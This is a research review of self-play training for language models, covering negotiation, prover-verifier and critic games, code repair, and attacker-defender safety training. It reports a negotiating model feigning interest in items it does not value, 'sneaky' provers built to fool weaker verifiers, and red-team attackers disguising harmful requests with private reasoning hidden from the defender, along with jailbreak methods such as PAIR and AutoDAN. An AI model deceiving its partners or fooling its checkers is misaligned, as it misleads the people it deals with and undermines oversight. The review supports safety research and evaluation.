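When both sides of these negotiations kept learning, their messages diverged from human language, a problem called *language drift*. The reward depends only on how the players divide the items, so the models had no incentive to keep using words as people do. To counter this, Lewis and colleagues trained only one side, against a frozen copy of the original imitation model, and followed every four reinforcement-learning updates with one update on human dialogues.

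They also tested a form of search in which the model drafted ten candidates for each message, simulated five continuations of the conversation from each, and sent the candidate with the best expected score. In the table, each pair of scores gives the model's average first and its partner's second, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

| Model | Scores with the imitation model | Scores with people | Deals with people |
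|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4, 5.5 | 4.7, 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1, 4.2 | 4.3, 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Search | 7.3, 5.1 | 5.2, 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3, 4.2 | 4.6, 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the model's score by 1.7 points against its training partner but lowered it by 0.4 points with people. Lewis and colleagues' claim that their reinforcement-learning models outperformed the imitation model with people is true only of negotiations that ended in a deal. In those, the imitation model averaged 6.2 points, the reinforcement-learning model 6.4, and the reinforcement-learning model with search 8.0.

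Adding reinforcement learning and search raised the two sides' combined score from 10.9 to 12.5 when the partner was the imitation model, but lowered it from 10.5 to 8.8 when the partner was a person. The trained models tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the imitation model than on people, who often chose to score zero rather than give in.

Some of the tactics were deceptive. In one game, only the two hats were worth anything to the model, at 5 points each. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it offered to give up the books as well, and the person accepted. The model scored 10 and the person 6. Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases of the model feigning interest in items it didn't value, as it did with the books. Nobody had designed this behavior, and they don't report how often it happened. The model in this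 game used both reinforcement learning and search, so the example doesn't show which was responsible.

### Advice from a critic

Models can also learn to bargain harder without any change to their weights. In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (Fu, Khot and colleagues, 2023), one model asked $20 for a balloon and another offered $10. After each game, a critic read the conversation and gave one player three suggestions, such as acting surprised at the other side's price. The critic ran on the same model as the player it advised. That player then tried again with the old conversation and the advice in its prompt, while its opponent, always GPT-3.5 Turbo, started without either.

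The table shows sellers' average prices over 500 games. For the human advice, Fu and colleagues drew three suggestions at random from a list of ten they had written in advance, so the advice didn't depend on what had happened in the game.

| Seller | Before advice | After AI advice | After human advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $16.26 | $17.03 | $16.83 |
| Claude Instant | $14.74 | $15.98 | $16.33 |
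| Claude 1.3 | $15.40 | $16.98 | $16.89 |

Buyers were harder to improve than sellers. Advice saved GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Instant no more than $0.50 on average, while the stronger Claude 1.3 and GPT-4 saved $1.20 and $3.00. Two other models did not reach this stage. Cohere's model turned down $10 as a seller and then accepted $8, and AI21's Jurassic-2 repeated its old strategy regardless of the critic's advice. In a further 200 runs of five rounds each, Claude Instant improved as a seller only after the first round and did not improve as a buyer.

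As sellers' prices rose, more negotiations ended without a sale. If the balloon is worth $10 to the seller, raising the average price from $16 to $17 increases the profit on each sale from $6 to $7, so total profit rises only if sales fall by less than a seventh. The game doesn't set a value for the balloon, so the prices alone aren't enough to determine whether the advice left sellers better off. The opponent in every price comparison was GPT-3.5 Turbo. A human buyer might have walked away sooner, as people did from the models that Lewis and colleagues trained.

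### Ten rounds of filtered imitation

Liao and colleagues returned to Deal or No Deal with a much larger model, GPT-3.5, and used no human negotiations in their main experiments. They trained it separately on the mixed-motive, cooperative (shared-score) and zero-sum versions. Each round of training had three steps:

1. Two copies of the model play 500 games. Each game produces two transcripts, one from each player's side, with that player's score.
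2. The researchers keep the transcripts with above-average scores.
3. They fine-tune the model on those transcripts, and the new model plays the next 500 games.

This procedure only imitates successful attempts, so the model has to succeed sometimes before it can improve. In early trials, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B scored above zero too rarely for the procedure to improve them.

Crowd workers played 1,175 games against the models and earned a bonus for each point. The table gives the figures from the paper's December 2024 revision. Liao and colleagues stopped after ten rounds because scores then levelled off or fell.

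| Game and partner | Score before | Score after | Gain | Deals before | Deals after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-motive, itself | 0.4 | 5.8 | 14× | 6.8% | 96.4% |
| Cooperative, itself | 0.7 | 12.1 | 17× | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Mixed-motive, people | 0.8 | 4.9 | 6× | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Cooperative, people | 4.6 | 11.6 | 2.5× | 32.7% | 64.0% |

The gains look enormous mainly because GPT-3.5 could hardly finish a game at first. It invented items, lost track of its own values and submitted proposals that didn't add up. Ten alternative prompts helped little, with an average score of 0.38 in the mixed-motive game. GPT-4 averaged 4.3 against itself without any training.

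In the mixed-motive game against itself, the model's score and its rate of deals both rose about 14-fold. With people, both rose about sixfold, the score from 0.8 to 4.9 and the rate of deals from 13.3% to 76.5% of games. Points per deal with people rose only from about 6.0 to 6.4, so very little of that improvement came from better deals.

Liao and colleagues reach the same conclusion from correlations. In mixed-motive games with people, the correlation between the number of training rounds and the score was 0.29 over all games, but −0.04 over games that ended in a deal. In games between copies of the model, it was still 0.34 over games that ended in a deal. The deals between copies seemed to improve with training, but this improvement did not carry over to people. 67% of the deals people made with the model were Pareto-optimal before training, and 64% were after.

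The cooperative result with people depends on the checkpoint chosen. The score peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round. The highest possible average in this game is 15, so a model that reached a deal in 64% of games could not have averaged much more than 9.6, about twice the starting score. The starting score was also much higher with people than in self-play, because people steered the untrained model away from mistakes, for example by telling it which items to propose. They had less reason to help it in the mixed-motive game.

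These tests were fairly small. The 1,175 games covered roughly two dozen models, or about 50 games each, so the starting score of 0.8 probably comes from six or seven deals.

Imitating better players worked about as well as self-play. After fine-tuning on 300 successful games between people, GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 with people in the mixed-motive game, compared with 4.9 after self-play from scratch. Two rounds of self-play then raised the score from 4.8 to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5. In the cooperative game, GPT-3.5 scored 11.0 with people after fine-tuning on GPT-4's games, and self-play added at most 0.7. Most of what GPT-3.5 learned from self-play in these games was how to complete the task, though self-play is still useful where there are no good examples to imitate.

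### A convention that no person shares

Each player is supposed to submit a list of the items it will receive, but in the zero-sum version the trained model developed a private convention of listing the items the other player should receive.

Suppose players A and B are dividing the three books, three hats and one ball, and agree that A gets the books. If both players follow the model's convention, A submits the hats and the ball, and B submits the books. The two lists still add up to the whole pool, so the program accepts the deal, although it gives each player the wrong items. If B is a person, B also submits the hats and the ball. The lists then contain six hats, two balls and no books, and both players score zero.

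In preliminary tests with people, about 95% of games ended without a deal. The model also failed to improve against GPT-4, even as it reached more deals with itself. Liao and colleagues think the cause was a shortage of successful games. When only a few transcripts pass the filter, examples of a strategy that succeeded by accident can make up much of the next round's training data.

The equilibrium guarantee for zero-sum games doesn't rule out this failure, because no opponent can exploit a model that never closes a deal.

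In the other two versions, the model's language remained usable with people, although its style changed. Cooperative conversations grew longer, and the players often listed their exact values. Some people didn't read the longest messages to the end, so their deals failed. Mixed-motive conversations became shorter and used fewer different words. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may not have been enough for the model to adapt too closely to itself, or that larger language models may be more resistant to drift.

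Liao and colleagues also found that training made the model's statements more accurate. GPT-4 labelled 27% of messages and proposals in mixed-motive games as false or inconsistent before training and 6% afterwards. They contrast this with earlier evidence that self-play increases deception, but the two findings are compatible because the labels don't cover every kind of deception. GPT-4 looked for false claims about an item's value, impossible proposals and proposals that broke an agreement, so it would not flag a player for asking for worthless books in order to give them up later. The labelled games were between copies of the model, so they don't measure how honest it was with people.

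### Keeping plans close to human play

Self-play can produce conventions that are incompatible with human ones even when players exchange no messages. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory and need allies to gain it, but they can break any promise. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier self-play program that played without dialogue. It was superhuman in two-player zero-sum versions of the game but did poorly in games with several people, because its moves did not fit what human allies expected.

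Their own program, Cicero, used self-play only to train the part that evaluates positions and chooses moves, and a KL penalty kept that part close to human play. Its dialogue model learned from human games, using a dataset with about 12.9 million messages. The planning method, piKL, assumes that each player weighs expected value against such a penalty, with weight $\lambda$. At each step of the calculation, player $i$ chooses an action $a$ with probability proportional to $\tau_i(a)\exp(Q_i(a)/\lambda)$, where $\tau_i$ is an *anchor policy* trained to imitate people and $Q_i(a)$ is the action's expected value. This solution has the same form as the opponent's update in SPIN.

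Suppose people choose move X 90% of the time and move Y 10% of the time, but Y is worth 0.1 more. With $\lambda=1$, the formula gives Y a probability of 11%. With $\lambda=0.1$, it gives 23%, and with $\lambda=0.01$, almost 100%. Cicero used a larger $\lambda$ to predict other players' moves than to choose its own, so its predictions stayed close to human play, but it could still choose a strong move that people would usually overlook.

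The dialogue model then received the chosen plan, which included the moves Cicero intended to make and the moves it wanted from its partner, and wrote a message to match. This kept Cicero largely honest about its current plans, although it could change them later. Filters removed many messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much.

In 40 games in an online league, Cicero averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. These results are much stronger evidence of success with people than a rise from 0.8 to 4.9 in a game that the untrained model could barely play. But only the full system took part, so the results don't show how much the human anchor contributed apart from the search, the filters and the dialogue model.

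The league results also don't show that Cicero negotiates well. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) had versions of Cicero play one another in 180 games, with three of the seven players able to send messages. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, the territories that decide the game. The most useful form of communication added only 0.2 centres more than random messages did, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Communication could matter more with human allies, but this test didn't include any.

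Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran about two dozen games with people and asked the human players to mark lies and guess which players were programs. Cicero won nearly every game, but people could reliably identify it, and it was less persuasive and less deceptive than human players. In the original league, no message during a game showed that anyone suspected a program, but the players had not been told to look for one and had only five minutes to negotiate each turn.

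### Testing models that already reach deals

Newer negotiation models may start with far fewer failed deals than GPT-3.5 did. In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), model judges scored dialogues between pairs of personas, and the agreement rate rose from about 92% to about 97% over 1,900 training updates. When nearly every negotiation already ends in agreement, a test has to measure how good the deals are for each party.

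*PieArena* (2026) offers a suitable design for such a test, although it aims to rank negotiating agents, not to evaluate self-play training. In one exercise, students completed 89 negotiations with an agent, and 92.1% ended in a deal. The researchers randomised who spoke first and which of two agent configurations each student faced. In a later exercise, the students had just been taught how to trade concessions across several issues, which makes them more demanding partners than untrained crowd workers. Researchers could use the same design to compare checkpoints from before and after self-play, recording both sides' scores as well as the number of deals.

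## Experiments that set a writer against a checker

Unlike a negotiation, a mathematics problem has a correct answer, and a program can be tested. Several research teams have used this to set up games between a writer and a checker. The writer produces a solution, a reasoning step or a piece of code that may contain an error, and the checker has to detect or repair any error. Known answers or tests determine the result, whereas in a debate the players have to persuade a judge. If both sides improve, the errors get harder to catch, and the checker gains training examples that people don't have to label.

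### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) began by rewarding a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct final answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, used several methods for each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. According to OpenAI, where the researchers worked, people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

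The researchers' remedy was a *prover–verifier game*. The prover writes solutions, and a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute scores how likely each one is to be correct. A prompt tells the prover to be either helpful, by writing correct solutions that convince the verifier, or sneaky, by writing wrong ones that do. Each round has two stages:

1. A fresh verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using examples from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds.
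2. A fresh prover learns both roles by reinforcement learning against that verifier, on a separate set of problems.

The prover's reward depends on how far a solution's score is above the average for the same problem and role. For a solution 0.8 above average, the rewards are:

| Solution | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.8 above average | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong, 0.8 above average | −0.8 | +0.8 |
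| Average or below, correct or wrong | −1 | −1 |

The reward in the last row puts convincing the verifier first. An alternative that put correctness first worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles soon developed such different styles that the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

In later rounds, the sneaky prover's errors became more subtle. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The sneaky solution set out every step clearly but gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This error raised the number of gallons needed from three to four and each flatmate's share from $75 to $100.

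Kirchner and colleagues analyse an idealised game in which the verifier commits to its strategy first. They prove that at an equilibrium, the helpful prover is always correct and convincing, and the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover could write. The theorem doesn't show that a small verifier can reach this equilibrium. In practice, new sneaky provers generally needed more training to fool the verifiers from later rounds. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and the verifier did not become more robust when the two had equal compute. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poor training settings as the cause.

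In the main human study, 75 people made 15,983 judgments of solutions, again with 45 seconds for each. They judged the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds faster and more accurately than those from earlier rounds. By the end, the prover solved many more problems than the original model, and people judged its solutions about as well as the original's. Despite the paper's title, the game did not make solutions more legible than the original model's.

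It also reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

The evidence that people also found the sneaky solutions harder to judge is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain why their accuracy fell. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed, but they report its result in the abstract without that warning.

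Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work. A solver trains only for correctness, and a translator then learns to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. In their tests with small open models, the solver was right on 57.0% of problems and the translator on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game. They concede that this version may also have scored lower because it did not reason before writing the proof. They did not test the translations on people. The translator keeps the solver's wrong answers too, and people may find a tidy argument for a wrong answer harder to reject than a messy one.

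### Planting errors for a critic

A solution can reach the right answer through a bad step, so some researchers train models to check each step. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, a different group from the Chen and colleagues who developed SPIN, do this with a Self-Play Critic. Two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct play a generator that plants errors and a critic that looks for them:

1. A solver model writes a correct solution, and the generator rewrites one step to contain an error, such as a miscalculation or a misused formula.
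2. The solver finishes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered version.
3. The critic reads the solution up to the altered step and decides whether that step is correct. If it catches the error, it scores +1 and the generator −1. If it misses the error, the scores are reversed.

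The generator also loses if its step fails the test in step 2. The critic has to judge unaltered steps as well, so it can't win by rejecting everything.

The test uses known final answers, but it is less exact than checking an answer directly because it measures whether a step keeps the solver from reaching the right answer, not whether the step is false. A correct but confusing step could therefore be counted as an error, and a false step would not be counted if the solver sometimes recovers from it.

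Before the game, Chen and colleagues trained the critic on about 21,800 critiques. Another model wrote the critiques, GPT-4 shortened them, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with human labels in PRM800K, a large collection of labelled reasoning steps. The self-play stage needed no new human labels, but the critic's initial training relied on existing ones.

The table shows accuracy on three benchmarks, each with equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, so guessing would score about 50%. ProcessBench contains solutions by twelve models, and DeltaBench contains long reasoning by models such as DeepSeek's R1.

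| Critic | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 62.8 | 52.8 | 48.2 |
| After imitation | 70.8 | 71.0 | 54.9 |
| After one round of self-play | 76.8 | 72.8 | 58.8 |
| After two rounds | 77.7 | 75.8 | 60.5 |

These tests use errors that models made in their own attempts, so the critic's skill did transfer from planted errors to natural ones. Still, more than half of the total gain on every benchmark came from imitation. The DeltaBench result is also less useful than the average suggests, because the share of errors that the critic caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8% during self-play, while the share of correct steps that it accepted rose from 45.9% to 68.2%. Someone who mainly wants a critic to catch errors in long reasoning might prefer the version from before self-play.

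It is also unclear how much the generator's adaptation helped. The first round, which used a generator that had not yet trained in the game, produced 6.0 of the 6.9 points that self-play added on ProcessBench, but only 1.8 of the 4.8 points it added on PRM800K.

Updating both players together did not keep the game balanced, although it tends to when they have the same task. After one round, the new generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered the ProcessBench score from 76.8 to 72.0. Chen and colleagues instead had the new generator play the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. They then produced the final critic by training the original one only on the games it had played in both rounds.

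### Bugs that drift away from human ones

Code repair allows stricter checking because unit tests run the program and check its behaviour. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, as both bug generator and fixer. The generator edits a correct program so that it still runs but fails at least one test. The fixer receives the task, the broken program and the test output, and makes four separate repair attempts.

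Each attempt that passes all the tests earns the fixer 1 point. The generator earns 1 point if one, two or three attempts succeed, loses 0.2 if none or all of them do, and loses 1 if its bug is invalid. The game therefore isn't zero-sum, and the generator does best with bugs of medium difficulty.

A repair that fails the tests earns no reward, but the tests don't make the bugs realistic. A programmer might type "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", but the generator could earn the same reward by making a function fail only on lists of exactly seven items, as long as a test included such a list. As training continues, the generator produces more of the bugs that the current fixer can sometimes repair, and the fixer specialises in those. Language drift in negotiation has a similar cause.

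Choi and colleagues found this pattern when they tracked training. The generator's bugs became harder for a frozen fixer to repair, and the fixer became better at fixing a frozen generator's bugs, so both were learning the game. On realistic bugs, however, the fixer improved early and then got worse, especially on bugs that people had written or edited.

To limit the drift, they *anchored* self-play to 900 reference bugs, divided equally among the four sources in the table below. The fixer sometimes trained on a reference bug instead of a generated one. The generator earned a bonus when its edit was more similar to the reference edits than its recent edits had been. A separate model measured the similarity by converting each edit into a list of numbers.

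The test used 127 new programming tasks, each with one bug from every source. The table shows the percentage of bugs that each model repaired in one attempt. The third row is a control in which the generator stayed frozen and the fixer trained on the generator's bugs and the reference bugs.

| Training | Human | Human-edited model code | Qwen-7B | gpt-oss-20b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
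| None | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
| Plain self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| Frozen generator | 58.3 | 30.7 | 10.2 | 12.6 | 27.9 |
| Anchored self-play | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

Anchored self-play repaired about 183 of the 508 bugs and plain self-play about 148.

In this table, plain self-play does better on human-written bugs than the untrained model, although Choi and colleagues say that it makes a model worse at repairing them. The decline they describe is from an earlier peak in the same run, and they used separate validation tasks to choose which checkpoints to test. When they repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model, plain self-play ended 0.8 points, or about one bug, below the untrained model on each of the two sources that involved people. In another comparison, plain self-play with the Qwen model repaired 31.7% of human-written bugs. Choi and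 colleagues don't explain why this is so far below 63.7%, though a later checkpoint could account for it. The evidence that repair gets worse if plain self-play goes on too long is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leaves a model worse than it started.

About three-quarters of anchoring's advantage over plain self-play came from the two kinds of model-written bugs. On human-written bugs, the advantage was 1.3 points, or fewer than two bugs. The score on these bugs rose to 67.5 when all the reference bugs were human-written, but was 65.4, about the same as with the full mixture, when they all came from sources that involved a model. Anchoring seems to do more than teach the model what human bugs look like.

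The large gain appeared only when the reference bugs were added to the fixer's training and the similarity bonus was used too. Adding the bugs alone raised plain self-play's average only from 29.1 to 29.5, and the bonus alone raised it to 30.9. But the reference bugs came from the same four sources as the test bugs, which may have made the combined gain larger than it would be elsewhere. On DebugBench, an outside benchmark, the untrained model repaired 55.0% of bugs, plain self-play 58.7% and anchored self-play 60.3%.

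Even the human-written bugs in the main test were planted on purpose. Two annotators made one to four small edits to correct programs, with instructions to imitate realistic errors.

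## Research experiments with attackers and defenders

Safety games rely on models as judges because no program can test whether an answer would help someone do harm, the way unit tests can check whether code works. The experiments in this section use small open models, unlike OpenAI's production run with GPT-Red.

### One round of Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues, a team that overlaps with SPIRAL's but has a different first author, built Self-RedTeam around WildJailbreak, a public collection of synthetic harmful and harmless requests. A harmful seed might ask for a program that deletes government files, and a harmless one for a program that reads public government files. Each round has four steps:

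1. The model plays the attacker and rewrites a seed. It has to disguise a harmful seed without losing the harmful intent, or make a harmless seed look suspicious while keeping it harmless.
2. The same model plays the defender and answers the rewritten request without seeing the seed.
3. WildGuard, a safety classifier with 7 billion parameters, judges whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
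4. Both roles receive rewards based on those labels, and training updates the weights they share.

In each role, the model reasons privately before it writes its public text. The other role doesn't receive this reasoning and the classifier doesn't score it, so the attacker can plan a disguise without revealing it to the defender. The attacker rewrites only half of the 26,000 seeds. The defender answers the other half as written, so it also trains on undisguised requests.

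When the defender is strong, its average reward is high and the attacker's is low, which could distort the updates to their shared weights. Suppose the defender scores +2 in three games and −2 in a fourth, and the attacker scores the reverse. The average across both roles is zero, and measuring rewards against it would give one successful attack the same weight as one failed attack. Liu and colleagues instead subtract each role's average from its rewards and divide by that role's standard deviation. The successful attack then has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so the rare success counts three times as much as each failure. They found this step critical for teaching one model two opposed roles.

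### The cost of refusing everything

Harmless seeds are there to make it costly for the defender to refuse everything. In the game's reward table, the defender earns $h$ for a harmless reply and $q$ for correctly deciding whether to refuse, and loses the same amounts when it fails. With both set to 1 for illustration, three simple defenders would score:

| Defender | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Average of the two |
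|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Does whatever the user asks | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refuses only harmful requests | +2 | +2 | +2 |

If every seed were harmful, a defender that refused everything would earn the top score. An even mix of harmful and harmless seeds halves that defender's score. The attacker also benefits from provoking *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, because a refusal on a harmless seed raises the attacker's reward from −2 to 0.

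The classifier labels the rewritten request, and the attacker loses points if this label doesn't match the seed's. This stops the attacker from passing off harmless requests as harmful ones. But it also discourages disguises good enough to fool the classifier, which may be the attacks a defender most needs to practise against.

### Supervised training to preserve conversation

Self-play with private reasoning made the models worse at ordinary conversation. Qwen2.5-14B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues therefore added supervised fine-tuning on 30,000 ordinary examples. The original model wrote the answers, then wrote reasoning that could have led from each prompt to its answer. Each training step combined the supervised loss with the loss from the game.

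The win rate recovered to 38.1%, but the attack success rate on WildJailbreak's disguised requests rose from 27.2% to 37.2%. A simpler version, with no private reasoning and no supervised training, had a win rate of 37.7% and an attack success rate of 30.8%. It answered 94.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, compared with 96.9% for the full method. For this model, the private reasoning seems to have caused most of the drop in win rate that the supervised training then reversed.

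Private reasoning was much more useful for Llama-3.1-8B. Without it, the model answered only 52.8% of the harmless prompts after self-play. Adding private reasoning raised that to 85.2%, and adding supervised training raised it to 93.6%.

### Results on fixed prompts

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on 14 benchmarks, 11 of which use fixed prompts. One model was an "abliterated" Llama, a version with its safety behaviour removed. In the table, the control is a defender trained without an attacker. Both methods include the supervised training, and all figures are percentages on WildJailbreak.

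| Model | Attack success: before | Control | Self-RedTeam | Harmless prompts answered: before | Control | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 | 65.5 | 53.9 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 56.6 | 48.9 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 25.9 | 21.4 | 98.4 | 94.1 | 93.6 |
| Abliterated Llama | 99.1 | 43.2 | 24.0 | 99.2 | 89.4 | 80.6 |

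Liu and colleagues report safety improvements of up to 95% in their abstract. That figure matches Llama's result on plain harmful requests from another benchmark, where attack success fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, attack success fell by between 38% and 68% for the four models with prior safety training.

Self-RedTeam blocked more WildJailbreak attacks than the control for every model, though it also answered fewer harmless prompts. Liu and colleagues reported an average safety advantage of 17% for Qwen2.5-14B. But on DAN, a benchmark of jailbreak prompts that people shared online, Self-RedTeam did slightly worse than the control for all four models with prior safety training. Some of what the models learned may therefore be specific to WildJailbreak, which supplied Self-RedTeam's seeds.

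The control also doesn't isolate the effect of an adapting attacker. Liu and colleagues describe it as training on static attacks, but the training prompts they list are WildJailbreak's plain requests. Self-RedTeam's defender also trained on disguised requests, and a fixed set of those might have helped just as much.

The gains don't seem to come from exploiting WildGuard, the classifier used both in training and to score some of the tests. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different classifier and used WildGuard only for testing, attack success on WildJailbreak fell further, to 44.1%.

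They also compared Self-RedTeam with two defences that don't train an attacker model, LLM-LAT and CircuitBreaker. LLM-LAT cut the success rate of HarmBench's disguised prompts against Llama to 2.3%, compared with 13.8% for Self-RedTeam. But the share of harmless prompts Llama answered on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. On Llama, CircuitBreaker blocked more attacks than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and DAN but fewer on WildJailbreak, and had a similar over-refusal rate. It had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

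### Variety of attacks

An attacker that trains against a fixed defender can keep using one method that works. If the defender learns to resist that method, the attacker has to find another. Liu and colleagues compared the attacks by meaning and found them 17.8% more diverse with self-play than with attacker-only training. GPT-4o also sorted the attacks into 35 tactics. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of the attacks from attacker-only training, while no tactic exceeded 30% with self-play.

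More varied attacks didn't reliably produce a safer defender. Self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks, but for Qwen2.5-3B it resulted in a 31.6% attack success rate on WildJailbreak, compared with 51.0% with private reasoning. For the two larger Qwen models, attack success was 4 to 6 points lower with private reasoning. Private reasoning affects both how the attacker writes and how the defender answers, and these runs don't isolate either effect.

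### Attacks that adapt to the defender

Fixed benchmarks can't measure how well a defender handles an attacker who responds to its refusals. Liu and colleagues tested the Qwen models with three adaptive methods. X-Teaming attacks over several turns of conversation, PAIR refines a single prompt by trial and error, and AutoDAN searches for a readable prompt that works. The table gives attack success rates in percent, before and after Self-RedTeam.

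| Model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.0 → 62.0 | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.0 → 80.0 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0 → 66.0 | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 |

Liu and colleagues give no unit for the X-Teaming figures, but they are almost certainly percentages, because read that way each one corresponds to a whole number of the 50 harmful behaviours tested. For Qwen2.5-14B, X-Teaming succeeded on 38 behaviours before training and 33 afterwards. The difference of five could easily be partly due to chance.

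The safety theorem guarantees safe replies at equilibrium only for single exchanges, so the X-Teaming results don't contradict it. But PAIR and AutoDAN, which each use a single prompt, succeeded more than 10% of the time against the best defender. During training, the defender's rate of harmless replies to the attacker it trained with levelled off near 100%. At equilibrium, no other attacker could have done better than that one, so training probably stopped before reaching equilibrium. However, the adaptive tests used different judges, which may explain some of the difference in success rates.

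### Separate attackers and defenders

In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues train two separate models, an attacker and a defender. For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender answers each of them twice. A judge compares the defender's answers in pairs instead of scoring each one. It picks the more helpful answer if the seed is harmless and the better deflection, an answer that offers safe information on a related subject, if the seed is harmful. When comparing the attacker's prompts, the judge reverses these criteria and picks the prompt that draws more help with a harmful seed or a better deflection of a harmless one. A prompt that changes the seed's meaning loses to one that preserves it. Both models then train on the winners and losers with the DPO loss. To steady training, new prompts and answers are generated by a copy of each model whose weights are a running average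 of its recent weights.

Paulus and colleagues also retested Self-RedTeam, using its published Qwen model and a Llama model that they trained with its public code. They had an interest in the result because their own method, AdvGame, competes with Self-RedTeam, but the retest is still a useful check by an outside group. The first four columns give attack success rates in percent, and the last gives the percentage of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that the model answered.

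| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | PAIR | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 45.0 | 100.0 |
| With Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 37.2 | 98.4 |
| With AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 94.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 42.5 | 98.8 |
| With Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 23.7 | 72.8 |
| With AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 42.0 | 9.1 | 69.9 |

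The retest reproduced Self-RedTeam's gains on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. Qwen showed no gain on DAN, however, and PAIR's success rate against it fell by 17%, compared with 39% in Liu and colleagues' test. The Llama model refused far more harmless prompts than Liu and colleagues had found, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 29.9 to 13.1. This is closer to what they found without supervised training, so the retest may have left out that part of the method.

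AdvGame blocked more attacks than Self-RedTeam in most of these tests, but Llama no longer answered about 30% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. Paulus and colleagues call the loss of compliance slight, which is much more accurate for Qwen than for Llama. On XSTest's harmless prompts, Llama's compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0%, so over-refusal depends heavily on the test.

AdvGame's better defence may come more from its training method than from its game. One variant kept the separate models and non-zero-sum game but used scalar rewards and a reinforcement-learning method closer to Self-RedTeam's. Attack success rates against Qwen rose to 14.9% on HarmBench, 22.3% on WildJailbreak and 31.7% on DAN, which removed most of AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and DAN. AdvGame also had a larger judge, with 32 billion parameters for the Qwen runs, and a budget of up to 768 GPU-hours,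 compared with about 8 to 16 for Self-RedTeam's runs.

Paulus and colleagues also ran the fixed-attacker control that Self-RedTeam lacks. Their fixed attacker learned the required output format but not how to write better attacks. Attacks on the defender trained against it succeeded 5.1% of the time on HarmBench, 16.6% on WildJailbreak and 15.0% on DAN. Training the attacker too lowered these rates further, to 4.7%, 8.5% and 10.3%. Training against the fixed attacker therefore achieved at least four-fifths of the total reduction on each benchmark.

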